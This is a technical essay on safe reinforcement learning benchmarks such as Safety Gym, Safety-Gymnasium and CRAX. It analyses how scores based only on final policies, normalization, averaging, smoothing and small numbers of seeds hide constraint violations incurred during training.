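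The cost rate also covers all of the agent's experience, which "Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" requires of any measure of safety regret. Suppose an agent incurs a cost of 40 per episode while it gathers data, because it tries random variations of its actions, and 20 per episode in tests without that randomness. A regret measure based on the tests would miss half of the cost incurred during training.

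*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests ranking every training run whose final policy meets the cost budget above every run whose final policy exceeds it. Between two runs of equal length that both meet the budget, one is better if it has a higher return or a lower cost rate and does at least as well on the other measure.

Under this rule, training violations affect the ranking only among runs that pass the final test. A run that ends with a cost of 26 after staying under budget until then ranks below one that ends at 25 after thousands of episodes at 100. This ranking suits a designer who trains in simulation and deploys only the final policy, but not one who trains a robot among people.

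### The experiment and the unsafe steps it allowed

Ray and colleagues tested five algorithms: PPO, TRPO, PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO. PPO and TRPO are ordinary learners that limit how far each update changes the policy, and in these tests they received no information about cost. The Lagrangian versions add a multiplier to them.

Each episode lasted 1,000 steps and had a cost budget of 25. Point and Car trained for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, with three random seeds per task. The algorithms updated their policies every 30 episodes for Point and Car, and every 60 for Doggo. Ray and colleagues tuned the settings by hand and warned that the results might not show the best each algorithm could do.

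As in the earlier example, a robot that uses exactly its budget in each of the 10,000 episodes of a Point run takes 250,000 unsafe steps. A Doggo run is ten times as long and allows 2.5 million. Over all 18 tasks and three seeds, an algorithm could take 54 million unsafe steps without any policy going over budget.

### Scores relative to an unconstrained learner

Returns and costs differ widely between tasks, so Ray and colleagues divided each result by that of unconstrained PPO on the same task before averaging. The normalized return, violation and cost rate are

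$$\bar{J}_r=\frac{J_r}{J_r^{\mathrm{PPO}}},\qquad \bar{M}_c=\frac{\max(0,\,J_c-d)}{\max(\epsilon,\,J_c^{\mathrm{PPO}}-d)},\qquad \bar{\rho}_c=\frac{\rho_c}{\rho_c^{\mathrm{PPO}}}.$$

The constant $\epsilon$ is one millionth and prevents division by zero. Return and violation are measured at the end of training, while the cost rate is measured over the whole run. Suppose that on some task PPO has a return of 20 and a cost of 105, and another algorithm has a return of 5 and a cost of 33. The other algorithm's normalized return is 5/20, or 0.25. It exceeds the cost budget of 25 by 8, and PPO exceeds it by 80, so its normalized violation is 8/80, or 0.1.

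These are the averages over all 18 constrained environments:

| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

At the end of training, the Lagrangian methods had removed about 98% of PPO's excess cost but earned only a quarter to a third of PPO's return. CPO kept more than three quarters of PPO's return but removed only about 40% of the excess cost. CPO's higher return does not count under the ranking rule because its final policies exceeded the budget.

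OpenAI described the Lagrangian methods as "surprisingly better than CPO". The result was surprising because the 2017 experiments had found the opposite. On the Doggo tasks in Safety Gym, CPO's average violation was 1.065, so its final policies exceeded the budget by slightly more than those of PPO, which ignored cost. Ray and colleagues concluded that the new tasks were harder than those used in 2017. They had left out the failure predictor used in the earlier experiments, so the comparison doesn't show how the original version of CPO would have done.

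The result has held up in later tests. CPO exceeded the budget on all six tasks in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022). In *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization*, CPO also failed every test but earned the highest return on two of the four tasks. In *SteinGate* (2026), standard CPO's costs were still close to or above the limit for long periods of training.

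Results differed greatly between robots, which the 18-environment average doesn't show. TRPO-Lagrangian earned 57% of PPO's return with Point, 37% with Car and 5% with Doggo, which accounts for a third of the tasks. PPO-Lagrangian earned no return on average with Doggo. Both algorithms had very low violations with Doggo, but this is weak evidence that the robot learned to avoid hazards, because a robot that makes little progress may meet few of them. Ray and colleagues observed that the constrained algorithms struggled to learn to walk safely, whereas robots trained with the unconstrained ones walked well.

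The choice of tasks can also change the ranking. Across all 18 tasks, neither Lagrangian method beats the other, because TRPO-Lagrangian has the higher return and PPO-Lagrangian the lower cost rate. On the six tasks that Ray and colleagues recommended for researchers with less computing power, TRPO-Lagrangian has a much higher return (0.565 against 0.38) and a cost rate lower by 0.001, so it ranks higher under the rule. With three seeds per task, however, a difference of 0.001 is too small to be meaningful.

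### How reliably the Lagrangian methods enforced the limit

Ray and colleagues concluded that Lagrangian methods "more-or-less reliably enforce constraints". The violation scores support this for the final policies, at least on average. Even if every final policy were exactly on budget, the scores would tend to be above zero, because the formula replaces negative values with zero and so keeps only the upward errors. With the standard error of about 9 from the earlier 30-episode example, the measured excess for a policy with an expected cost of 25 would average about 3.6. On a task where PPO is 75 over budget, this gives a score of 0.05, which is higher than either Lagrangian method's score.

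The same averages could also hide a serious failure. PPO-Lagrangian would average 0.026 if its final policies were exactly on budget in 17 tasks and exceeded the budget in the remaining one by almost half as much as PPO did.

The remark does not fit the oscillation and overshoot that Stooke and colleagues, including Achiam, found during training in most of the same environments. Achiam concludes in his thesis that if the limit marks a margin from a catastrophe that must never happen, these oscillations rule out the ordinary Lagrangian method, however safe its final policy may be.

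*Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) trained a range of constrained algorithms for 10 million steps with five seeds each and counted their violations throughout training. TRPO-Lagrangian and two related methods achieved high reward but accumulated many violations.

### Cost rates against the target

Ray and colleagues drew the target cost rate of 0.025 as a dashed line on their plots for each task. Their results table gives only cost rates normalized by PPO's, so the target's value on that scale depends on PPO's cost rate. If PPO's rate on a task is 0.05, the normalized target is 0.5, and if PPO's rate is 0.2, it is 0.125. PPO-Lagrangian's average normalized cost rate of 0.245 would be about half the permitted rate on the first task and about twice the permitted rate on the second.

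Normalization can make a more dangerous task look safer. PPO-Lagrangian's average score was 0.299 on the level 1 tasks and 0.19 on the level 2 tasks, although level 2 has more unsafe objects. The score is divided by PPO's cost, which rises sharply at level 2, so the same number of unsafe steps produces a lower score.

The 2022 tests by As and colleagues allow a check on six individual tasks. They reran CPO and both Lagrangian methods to compare them with their own algorithm, LAMBDA, and published both actual and normalized cost rates for LAMBDA. Dividing LAMBDA's actual rate by its normalized rate gives PPO's reference rate on each task. Multiplying the other algorithms' normalized rates by that reference rate gives their actual rates. Rates above the target of 0.025 are in bold.

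| Task | PPO reference | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO | LAMBDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | **0.070** | **0.029** | **0.029** | **0.042** | **0.034** |
| PointGoal2 | **0.188** | **0.066** | **0.057** | **0.071** | **0.043** |
| PointButton1 | **0.126** | **0.030** | **0.028** | **0.062** | **0.038** |
| PointPush1 | **0.055** | 0.014 | 0.017 | **0.038** | 0.017 |
| CarGoal1 | **0.051** | 0.024 | **0.027** | **0.047** | **0.036** |
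| DoggoGoal1 | **0.060** | **0.042** | **0.037** | **0.046** | **0.046** |

CPO was above the target on all six tasks. TRPO-Lagrangian met it only on PointPush1, and PPO-Lagrangian met it only on PointPush1 and, narrowly, on CarGoal1. On PointGoal2, both Lagrangian methods averaged more than twice the target per episode.

The table also shows that normalized scores can be misleading. TRPO-Lagrangian's actual cost rate was twice as high on PointGoal2 as on PointGoal1, but its normalized score was lower (0.304 versus 0.405), which makes it look safer on PointGoal2.

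These rates come from early in training, when violations tend to be worst. The measurements by As and colleagues were taken after 1 million steps on the three Goal tasks for Point and Car, and after 2 million on the other tasks. Those training lengths are between a tenth and a fifth of a 2019 run for Point and Car, and 2% of a 2019 run for Doggo. A cost rate can fall later in the run, so these figures do not show where the 2019 curves ended.

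On PointGoal2, TRPO-Lagrangian took about 57,000 unsafe steps in its first million. To make up for these and finish a run of 10 million steps at the target, its cost would have to average about 21 per episode over the remaining 9,000 episodes. If it settled at exactly 25, its cost rate would approach the dashed line from above without ever reaching it.

The plain multiplier update tends to produce this outcome, because a multiplier that starts at zero grows only when cost exceeds the budget. If the multiplier is still positive at the end of training, the run has therefore incurred more total cost than its budgets allowed. The exception is a run that stays under budget for a long time while the multiplier is at zero, since those episodes lower the cost rate without lowering the multiplier. This may happen when a robot has not yet learned to move well enough to reach the hazards.

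### Learners that have to repeat their mistakes

All five algorithms in the 2019 experiment are model-free, meaning they do not learn to predict how the environment will respond to an action. They also have no replay buffer (a store of past experience), so they learn only from the latest batch.

Ray and colleagues thought there was a fundamental limit to how far such learners can reduce unsafe events during training, because the learners have to keep experiencing those events. They expected algorithms that remember past experience or learn a model of the environment to do better.

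This limit concerns how low the cost can go and does not by itself explain why learners exceed a budget of 25. A batch of 30 episodes that is exactly on budget contains 750 unsafe steps, which gives the algorithm plenty of examples to learn from. The argument is stronger as the budget approaches zero, since a perfectly safe batch contains no unsafe steps.

LAMBDA tests the alternative they recommended. It learns a model of the environment from stored experience and trains its policy mostly on imagined episodes. Its final policies met the budget on all six tasks, with costs between 9 and 23. But its cost rate during training was no better than that of the Lagrangian methods, with a normalized average of 0.466, compared with 0.399 for TRPO-Lagrangian and 0.407 for PPO-Lagrangian. On PointGoal2, LAMBDA's final policy had a cost of 9, but its training episodes averaged 43.

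The gain came from shorter training. On PointGoal1, LAMBDA took about 34,000 unsafe steps in a million and ended with a return of 18.8, slightly more than the PPO reference. Its average rate of unsafe steps was over budget, but a full-length run of 10 million steps that stayed exactly on budget would include 250,000 of them. As and colleagues left open how to satisfy the constraint during learning as well as at the end. They suggested telling the agent beforehand which states are unsafe, so that it could make its mistakes only in imagined episodes.

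## Safety-Gymnasium and later benchmarks

Safety Gym relied on mujoco-py, a package that connects Python programs to the MuJoCo physics simulator and received no updates after 2021. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the benchmark to run on MuJoCo directly and made it much larger. According to *CRAX*, Safety-Gymnasium is now the most widely used benchmark for safe learning with continuous controls. Its results tables leave out the cost rate over training that Ray and colleagues recommended.

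### A larger set of tasks

Safety-Gymnasium keeps the Point, Car and Doggo robots, the Goal, Button and Push tasks, and unsafe objects such as hazards, vases and gremlins. It adds the robots Ant, which has four legs, and Racecar, which steers with its front wheels.

Safety-Gymnasium also adds three kinds of task. Circle is a version of the circle task described earlier, with boundaries that cut off the circle's sides. In Run, a robot has to reach the far side of the map. In Velocity, a robot earns more reward the faster it runs, and each step above a speed limit incurs a cost of 1. Velocity tasks have none of the randomly placed hazards that make navigation unpredictable. In the tests by Ji and colleagues, the safe algorithms performed similarly on Velocity tasks, while their costs oscillated strongly on navigation tasks.

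Some tasks provide only camera images, with or without depth. In one, the robot operates machines on a construction site while avoiding obstacles and other robots. In another set of tasks, one simulated hand throws a ball for another to catch. The agent incurs a cost whenever a forefinger joint that can turn 20 degrees either way turns more than 10.

The multi-agent tasks divide one robot's body among several learners. For example, two learners might each control two of Ant's legs. The learners share a single reward, but each has its own costs and budget.

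The accompanying library, SafePO, contains 16 algorithms. Ji and colleagues ran them on 54 environments, 46 with a single learner and eight with several.

### Final scores and a partial view of training

The tables in *Safety-Gymnasium* give the average return and episodic cost from ten evaluation iterations over several seeds, with a cost budget of 25. Returns are relative to PPO's, as in Safety Gym, but costs are relative to the budget, so a normalized cost of 1 equals the budget.

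Averaging these scores over tasks can still hide violations. Ji and colleagues report that every safe algorithm kept its average cost within the limit on the Velocity tasks. TRPO-Lagrangian's cost averaged 0.98 times the budget over the six single-learner tasks, but it was 2.38 times the budget on the Humanoid task. Low costs on the other tasks offset this, as safe episodes offset unsafe ones in signed violation.

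No score in the tables covers the whole training run. A bar chart comes closest, by sorting the costs recorded during training into classes from "strongly safe" to "strongly unsafe". PPO-Lagrangian's costs were in the two extreme classes more often than CPO's, which stayed closer to the budget. Adding PID control to PPO-Lagrangian made strongly unsafe costs less frequent. The chart does not give the total cost above budget.

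The final scores alone give no reason to think that PID control made training safer. On the 20 navigation tasks at level 1, the final cost averaged 1.20 times the budget with PID control and 0.84 times without it. This is weak evidence against PID control, because its final cost was higher on ten tasks and lower on eight.

SafePO's default settings suggest how much cost the tables might leave out. The multiplier starts at 0.001, and Adam updates it every 20,000 environment steps with a learning rate of 0.035. If the cost stays above budget, the multiplier takes about 43 updates to reach 1.5, the value needed in the earlier example. With 1,000-step episodes, that is 860 episodes over budget. If the agent exceeds the budget by 23 per episode, as unconstrained PPO does at the end of training on PointGoal1, it incurs nearly 20,000 units of cost above budget before the penalty is large enough.

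The research group at Peking University that made SafePO also made a larger library, OmniSafe. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) likewise reports return and cost from ten evaluation iterations. It also plots both over 10 million training steps, with a dashed line at the budget. Readers can see the peaks in these curves but would have to estimate their total size by eye.

The final costs can also be unreliable. PPO-Lagrangian looks safe on CarButton1 in the SafePO results, with a final cost of 12, but unsafe in the OmniSafe results, with a final cost of 56 and a standard deviation of 90.

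Some OmniSafe algorithms end an episode as soon as its cost passes a set limit, so several of their final costs are exactly 25.00, a number that mainly reflects the cutoff. A robot that is unsafe at every step would reach the cutoff after about 25 steps and start a new episode. Training for 1,000 steps could therefore include 40 such episodes and 1,000 unsafe steps, which would show up in the cost rate.

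When all episodes have the same length, researchers could calculate a cost rate from the mean costs in OmniSafe's logs without running new experiments.

### Benchmarks that measured training

*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) built on Safety Gym, adding robot arms, a drone and "ghosts", which are hazards that move towards the robot. It set the cost budget to zero and used two seeds per task. It reported final return, final cost and Safety Gym's cost rate, which is the average cost per step over all of training. None of the algorithms tested reliably achieved zero violations.

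Results from a task with a three-jointed robot arm and eight hazards show why the third score is useful. The algorithm TRPO-SL has a safety layer that replaces any action it predicts to be unsafe with the nearest safe one. Its final cost was 0.48, compared with 2.14 for TRPO-Lagrangian. But its cost rate over all of training was twice as high, at 0.0115 compared with 0.0057. Over 6 million steps, that is 69,000 units of cost for TRPO-SL and about 34,000 for TRPO-Lagrangian.

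The likely cause is TRPO-SL's warm-up. For the first third of training, the agent learns without a constraint, and the algorithm uses the data from this period to train the safety layer. Unconstrained TRPO had a cost rate of 0.0293 on the same task. If the agent incurred cost at that rate during the warm-up, this period would account for 0.0098 of TRPO-SL's cost rate of 0.0115. A final score does not count the unsafe steps taken during the warm-up.

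An older benchmark, *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021), is closer to control engineering. Its tasks are balancing a pole on a cart and flying a simplified quadrotor. Yuan and colleagues plotted the share of time each controller spent violating a constraint against the amount of training data it had received. On the pole task, three safe methods ended with similar violation rates, but the two that started with an approximate physical model of the system needed far less data to reach that level than the third, PPO with a safety layer. Yuan and colleagues do not report the total number of violations during training or specify whether the curve comes from training or separate tests.

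Two benchmarks from 2025 test safe reinforcement learning outside robotics. HASARD uses scenes from a first-person shooter game, and SafeOR-Gym uses planning problems from operations research.

| Benchmark or library | Year | Final-policy scores | Measures of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym | 2019 | Return and episodic cost | Cost rate |
| safe-control-gym | 2021 | Tracking error and constraint violations | Curve of time in violation, with no total |
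| Safety-Gymnasium | 2023 | Return and episodic cost | Chart of costs by class, with no total |
| OmniSafe | 2023 | Return and episodic cost | Return and cost curves, with no total |
| GUARD | 2023 | Return and episodic cost | Cost rate |
| CRAX | 2026 | Return and episodic cost | Cumulative violation |

### CRAX

CRAX runs both the simulator and the learning algorithm on a graphics processor. On three tasks it shares with Safety-Gymnasium, its top speed was 25 to 180 times higher. *CRAX* estimates that its full set of experiments, which took two weeks on one processor, would have taken close to a year with Safety-Gymnasium.

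The benchmark has eight tasks, each with three difficulty levels. Three are versions of Goal, Circle and Push for a Point robot. In the other five, a humanoid runs under a speed limit (Velocity), a humanoid crouches beneath a low ceiling (Height), a two-legged walker steps between hazard zones (Pathway), a six-legged robot walks with some feet raised (Lift), and a robot arm reaches for a target (Reach).

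In several tasks, the cost reflects how serious a violation is, whereas Safety Gym's costs are either 0 or 1. In Pathway, the cost grows with the square of a foot's depth inside a hazard zone. In Height, it grows with the distance above the limit.

The main experiments compared seven safe algorithms with unconstrained PPO. Each run lasted 500 million steps, 50 times as long as a Point run in the original Safety Gym experiment. The budget was 25, and each result is an average over ten seeds and 128 test episodes.

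No algorithm was best on every task. P3O, which raises a penalty while the cost is over budget, had the highest return among safe policies in eight of the 24 combinations of task and level. FOCOPS, which limits how far each update can change the policy, did so in six. PPO-Lagrangian met the budget in 96% of the combinations but had the highest safe return in only two. These safety percentages depend on tiny differences in cost, because many final costs were almost exactly at the budget of 25. On Goal at level 1, PPO-Lagrangian passed with a cost of 24.9 and P3O failed with 25.2.

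### A score for violations during training

To compare methods over the whole run, *CRAX* defines cumulative violation as

$$\mathrm{CumViol}(\pi)=\frac{1}{d\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\max\big(0,\;\hat{C}^{\pi}(t)-d\big)\,dt.$$

Here $\hat{C}^{\pi}(t)$ is the measured episodic cost after $t$ environment steps, and training runs from $T_0$ to $T_1$. The score is the average amount by which cost exceeds the budget during training, divided by the budget, with steps within the budget counted as zero. With a budget of 25, a learner whose cost is 75 for half of training and within the budget for the rest scores 1, because it exceeds the budget by twice the budget for half the time.

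A second score, reward efficiency, measures how early a method learns. It is the average return over training divided by the best final return that any safe method achieved on the task. A method that reaches a high return early scores close to 1.

The training comparison covers four of the seven safe algorithms: PPO-Lagrangian, its PID-controlled version (PPO-PID), P3O and FOCOPS. It uses only level 1.

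Training and final scores differ most clearly on the humanoid running task. All four algorithms ended well within the budget, but all except FOCOPS had exceeded it during training.

| Algorithm on Humanoid Velocity, level 1 | Final return | Final cost | Cost during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2,443 | 12.0 | Exceeded the budget |
| PPO-PID | 2,416 | 14.3 | Exceeded it by less than PPO-Lagrangian |
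| P3O | 1,626 | 19.3 | Exceeded it by more than 25 on average |
| FOCOPS | 228 | 3.1 | Stayed within the budget |

FOCOPS had zero violation here because it barely learned to run, with a final return of 228 compared with 5,376 for unconstrained PPO. The zero violation is therefore weak evidence of how safely it explores.

P3O's average overshoot of more than 25 per episode also adds up to a large total. If every episode lasted the full 2,000 steps, the run had 250,000 episodes and more than 6 million units of cost above budget. If some episodes ended early because the robot fell, the run had more episodes, and the same average overshoot implies a larger total.

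Across the eight tasks, P3O had the highest mean reward efficiency, at 0.59, compared with 0.51 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.48 for PPO-PID. It also had the highest cumulative violation on five of the six tasks where violations occurred. *CRAX* reports that P3O had the highest violation on every task except Circle, but that count includes Height and Pathway, where no method exceeded the budget.

P3O's penalty rule is a likely reason for both the fast learning and the violations. The penalty weight starts at 0.01 and grows by 10% at each update while the cost is over budget, so it takes 49 such updates to reach 1. It grows at the same rate whether the cost is slightly or far above the budget. At first, the penalty is so small that the agent can pursue reward almost freely.

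### What the final scores hide about PID control

PPO-PID had a lower cumulative violation than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either exceeded the budget, but its final costs do not show this advantage. On Humanoid Velocity, its final cost was 14.3, compared with 12.0 for PPO-Lagrangian, and on Push it was 19.9, compared with 17.6. Judging the safety of learning by final cost would therefore favor the wrong algorithm on both tasks.

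The settings suggest why PPO-PID responds sooner. CRAX's controllers use the excess cost per step, so a 1,000-step episode that is 25 over budget has an excess of 0.025. PPO-Lagrangian multiplies this excess by 3 and adds 0.075 to its multiplier at each update. PPO-PID's proportional term multiplies the excess by 10 and contributes 0.25 at once.

This comparison also helps to separate violations caused by a slow multiplier from those caused by having to learn which behaviours are unsafe. Every method noticeably exceeded the budget on Push and Circle, and *CRAX* attributes this to the second cause. Both Lagrangian methods have to learn which behaviours are unsafe, but the one whose multiplier reacts faster violated the budget less, so at least part of the other's excess came from its slower multiplier.

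Final scores also don't show the effect of other settings. In a separate test on Goal, PPO-Lagrangian had final costs of 24.5, 24.9 and 25.0 with multiplier learning rates of 3, 10 and 30. Under plain updates, the multiplier needs only a tenth as much excess cost to reach the same value at a learning rate of 30 as at 3. Training violations could therefore have differed greatly between the three settings, but the results include only final return and cost.

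### How far to trust the score

*CRAX* is unclear about which cost the score uses. In one appendix, it defines the score using the "evaluated" cost, which suggests that the policy is tested separately. In another, it states that reported costs come from the episodes the agent runs to gather training data. If the costs come from separate tests, the score may miss violations caused by random exploration.

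The timing of the measurements is less of a concern. CRAX records costs every million steps, or 500 times per run. Since 2,048 copies of the simulator run in parallel, each copy advances only about 490 steps between measurements. A long violation is therefore unlikely to be missed.

A bigger problem is that long runs dilute early violations, as they do with cost rate. Suppose a learner exceeds its budget of 25 by 100 for the first 10 million steps, the usual length of a Safety Gym run, and is safe from then on. Its score is 4 after 10 million steps but only 0.08 after 500 million.

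Dividing by the budget makes scores comparable between tasks only relative to each task's budget. An episode lasts 200 steps in Reach and 2,000 in Push, so the same overshoot per episode is ten times as much excess cost per step in Reach. The costs also measure different things, from raised feet to excess speed.

The budget on Height and Pathway is too loose to test safety. Even unconstrained PPO ended within it at level 1, with a cost of 20.2 on Height and 15.0 on Pathway. Zero cumulative violation on these tasks is therefore not evidence that a method is safe, and including them in an average would make every method look safer.

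The harder levels tighten the limits or add hazards, so they could produce a different ranking. Some of the three safe algorithms left out of the training comparison still exceeded the budget at the end. PPO-Saute, which adds the remaining budget to the agent's observations, ended Humanoid Velocity with a cost of 480.

Some of the level 3 experiments deliberately start a safe algorithm from an unsafe policy. PPO trains without a constraint for the first half of the run, and the safe algorithm continues from the resulting policy for the second half. This improved the results on Pathway, but on Reach every safe algorithm except FOCOPS ended over budget. These results again describe only the end of training. They leave out the cost accumulated in the unconstrained half, just as GUARD's final scores leave out the cost accumulated during TRPO-SL's warm-up.

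The choice of simulator also affects violations. *CRAX* trained PPO-Lagrangian on closely matched Ant tasks in CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium, with the same speed limit, a cost budget of 25, and 2 million training steps. In both, the return reached about 3,000 and the cost oscillated around the budget, but in CRAX the cost overshot the budget less and the return levelled off after about 1 million steps, compared with 1.9 million in Safety-Gymnasium. The two versions differ in how they simulate contact with the ground and in details of the learning algorithm. Such differences can change the number of training violations even when the final results look the same, so counts from different benchmarks are not directly comparable.

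## How published results leave training violations out

A constrained learner needs to observe the costs of its actions to improve, so most training runs record every cost. When a paper gives no figure for training violations, the data were usually recorded but not reported. This can happen when researchers choose which policy to score, when they average, or when they decide which runs belong to the experiment. Most of these choices have a sensible purpose, and adding a sentence or a number would usually supply the missing information.

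### Scoring only the final policy

*TraCeS* is a useful case because it reports final scores and training costs separately. The method is meant for designers who cannot write down a cost function or a budget. It learns which steps to penalize using only labels that state whether an episode, or the first part of one, was still acceptable. After training, each policy ran for 100 episodes in separate environments, and the tables give averages over eight seeds. On the Circle tasks, training lasted 10 million steps with 500 steps per episode, so the final score excludes 20,000 training episodes for each seed.

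An appendix plots the costs from the training environment. The agent has to discover the constraint as it learns, so its costs fall below the budget only gradually. A reader can see roughly when this happened, but would have to measure the area between the cost curve and the budget line to find the total excess cost before then.

One comparison in *TraCeS* illustrates what final scores can miss. The network that interprets the labels is normally pretrained on stored data, but the researchers skipped this step in a test on four tasks. Final costs were between 17.7 and 23.5 without pretraining and between 19.5 and 23.3 with it, so all eight results were within the budget of 25. Rewards were lower without pretraining, which *TraCeS* attributes to noisy guidance early in training. Noisy guidance would probably also make the agent exceed the budget more often in that period, but the table for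 this test contains only final reward and cost. The cost rate and positive violation for each version would show whether this happened.

Learning curves show more than a final score does. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plots average episodic cost against environment steps on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Two such curves are hard to rank by eye if they cross several times, but printing the total cost beside each one would let readers rank them.

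### Testing a different policy from the one that gathers data

A curve can cover all of training and still omit the violations the agent commits while learning, if its points come from separate tests. *SGPC* (2026) adds a safety constraint to two off-policy algorithms, SAC and TD3, and evaluates them by test cost "after convergence". It also compares how early each method's test cost fell below the limit, which is more informative than a final score.

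TD3 explores by adding noise to its actions, and researchers usually switch the noise off for tests. The test curve can therefore be under the budget while the agent still exceeds it in training. The gap is likely to be largest where a small error can cause a violation, such as on a narrow path between hazards.

In *SafeDreamer*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) state which measurements come from training and which from evaluation. They measure return and episodic cost over ten test episodes with learning switched off, and calculate cost rate from costs incurred during training. Papers that use test curves could also specify whether exploration noise was on and include the training cost.

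A study can also count violations during training but leave out those during tests. In a simulator, 100 test episodes harm nobody, but on a physical robot, every test used to plot the curve could cause a collision. A hardware study would therefore have to count violations during both training and tests.

### Choosing the best checkpoint

Researchers often save copies of the policy during training. The SafePO library does this, and Ji and colleagues list model selection among the uses of its logs and saved models. This is not evidence that they chose favourable checkpoints for their own tables. Such selection is difficult to document from outside because researchers can do it without reporting it.

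If ten checkpoints each have an expected cost of 30, they all violate a budget of 25. If each measurement has a standard error of 9, as in the earlier example with 30 test episodes, there is a 97% chance that at least one checkpoint will appear to be within budget. The lowest of the ten measurements will average about 16.

Picking a checkpoint is reasonable if the designer will deploy only that checkpoint. The score should then come from new test episodes, which would bring the estimate back to about 30. The paper should also give the selection rule and the number of candidates. Researchers can make the score depend less on when training stops by averaging over a longer stretch of training. *CRAX* does this over the last 10% of the training curve when it calculates the best return on each task.

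### Averages that let safe runs offset unsafe ones

One table in *TraCeS* gives PPO-Lagrangian a mean cost of 17.8 on BallRun, a task in which a ball-shaped robot runs between two boundaries. This is under the budget of 25, so the policy counts as safe. But the standard deviation over the eight seeds is 28.9. Since costs cannot be negative, at least one seed must have had a cost of about 59 or more. For example, seven seeds at about 8 and one at 89 would produce the published figures.

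The same calculation gives an even worse seed on Hopper, a one-legged robot with a speed limit. RLSF, an earlier method that learns from feedback, has a mean cost of 20.4 on Hopper with a standard deviation of 44.2, so at least one of its seeds had a cost above 100. By contrast, TraCeS has a mean of 24.7 on BallRun with a standard deviation of 0.8, so no seed can have had a cost above 27. TraCeS has a higher mean than PPO-Lagrangian, but a designer who will deploy one trained robot would have good reason to prefer TraCeS.

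These are final costs, but averaging affects training curves in the same way. For $S$ seeds with costs $C_1,\dots,C_S$ at some point in training,

$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\max(0,\,C_s-d)\;\ge\;\max\Big(0,\;\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}C_s-d\Big).$$

The left side averages each seed's excess, and the right side is the excess of the average curve. In the BallRun illustration, the left side is 8 and the right side is 0. Researchers should therefore calculate each seed's positive violation before averaging, and report how many seeds exceeded the budget and the worst seed's cost.

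Averaging over tasks can hide violations in the same way, as it did for TRPO-Lagrangian on the speed-limit tasks. Readers can see this because Ji and colleagues also list the cost on each task.

A paper may also describe violations in words instead of counting them. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) acknowledges that its learned policy frequently violates the constraint on Safety-Gymnasium tasks, and attributes this to a setting that also brings much better rewards. The admission is helpful, but readers would want the share of episodes over budget to judge whether the better rewards justify the violations.

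### Smoothed and rescaled curves

A moving average can hide violations by averaging neighbouring updates, just as a mean across seeds can hide them by averaging runs. If a learner's cost is 10 at every update except one, where it jumps to 200, a moving average over 20 updates never rises above 19.5. The smoothed curve therefore stays under a budget of 25, even though the spike is eight times that budget. Smoothing hardly changes the total cost, so a reader could still estimate the cost rate from the curve, but the positive violation would appear to be zero. Researchers can keep the smoothed curve for legibility if they calculate the violation from the raw data and state the width of the window.

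Plots that include an unconstrained learner can also hide violations by the constrained ones. On the humanoid running task in *CRAX*, unconstrained PPO ended with a cost of 1,153 against a budget of 25. On a linear axis tall enough for PPO, the budget line is 2% of the way up. In a plot 8 centimetres high, a learner at twice its budget appears less than 2 millimetres above the line. A separate panel for the constrained methods, or a logarithmic axis, would make the difference visible.

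Percentage reductions have the same weakness. Ji and colleagues say PPO-Lagrangian cut PPO's cost by 98% on the speed-limit tasks. By the same calculation, TRPO-Lagrangian cut PPO's cost by 94% on the humanoid task, but its final cost was still 2.38 times the budget. A large reduction from a very high starting point can leave a policy unsafe, so any cost reported relative to PPO should also be reported relative to the budget.

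### Too few seeds

A paper can report every cost from its runs and still give a poor idea of an algorithm's usual behavior, because results can vary widely between random seeds. *CRAX* measured this variation by training all eight of its algorithms on the easiest level of all eight tasks, with 20 seeds each. It then calculated what the 95% confidence interval would have been with fewer seeds. The percentages below are the distance from the mean to either end of the interval, averaged over algorithms and over reward and cost.

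| Seeds | Half-width of the interval, as a share of the mean |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 90% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 5 | 22% |

For a policy with an average cost of 20, the figure for three seeds gives an interval from 12 to 28, so the result does not establish that the algorithm meets a budget of 25. With five seeds, the interval is about 15.6 to 24.4, just within the budget.

Small samples can also make results look more certain than they are. On Reach and Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree. A researcher with only those three runs could not have known this. The number of seeds needed also depends on the task. With ten seeds, the interval's half-width was about 5% on the easiest tasks and 30% on the hardest. On the hardest tasks, it was still about 30% with 20 seeds because the agent sometimes failed to learn a useful policy.

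The study covers final scores, so it does not establish how much training violations vary between seeds. They may vary less than final scores, because a total over the whole run averages out some of the noise. They may also vary more, if a few runs go badly wrong early. Publishing each seed's training violations would let others check.

### Costs outside the plotted run

Learning often begins before the first point on the training curve. For its main experiments, *TraCeS* pretrained its label network on an existing collection of recorded episodes, and it did the same for RLSF. Another agent incurred any cost in those episodes. If many teams share one collection, each new use adds no harm, so counting the full cost in every paper would be misleading. Researchers can instead name the collection and list its total cost separately.

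According to *TraCeS*, RLSF also samples episodes in a separate evaluation environment and selects some of them to learn the cost function. Its unsafe steps there contribute to learning but would not appear in a log of the training environment.

Pretraining without a constraint can add far more cost. *CRAX* includes experiments that start a safe algorithm from an unsafe policy, and the unconstrained half of each run lasts 250 million steps, or 250,000 episodes. On the hardest version of Goal, a fully trained PPO policy has a cost of 193 per episode. If the cost averaged that much during pretraining, the total would be about 48 million, nearly eight times what the budget would have allowed. Counting violations from the first step of pretraining would include this cost.

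Researchers also do runs that they never report in a paper, because the code had a bug, the agent learned nothing or the settings were poor. The largest group usually comes from the search for hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that researchers choose by trial and error.

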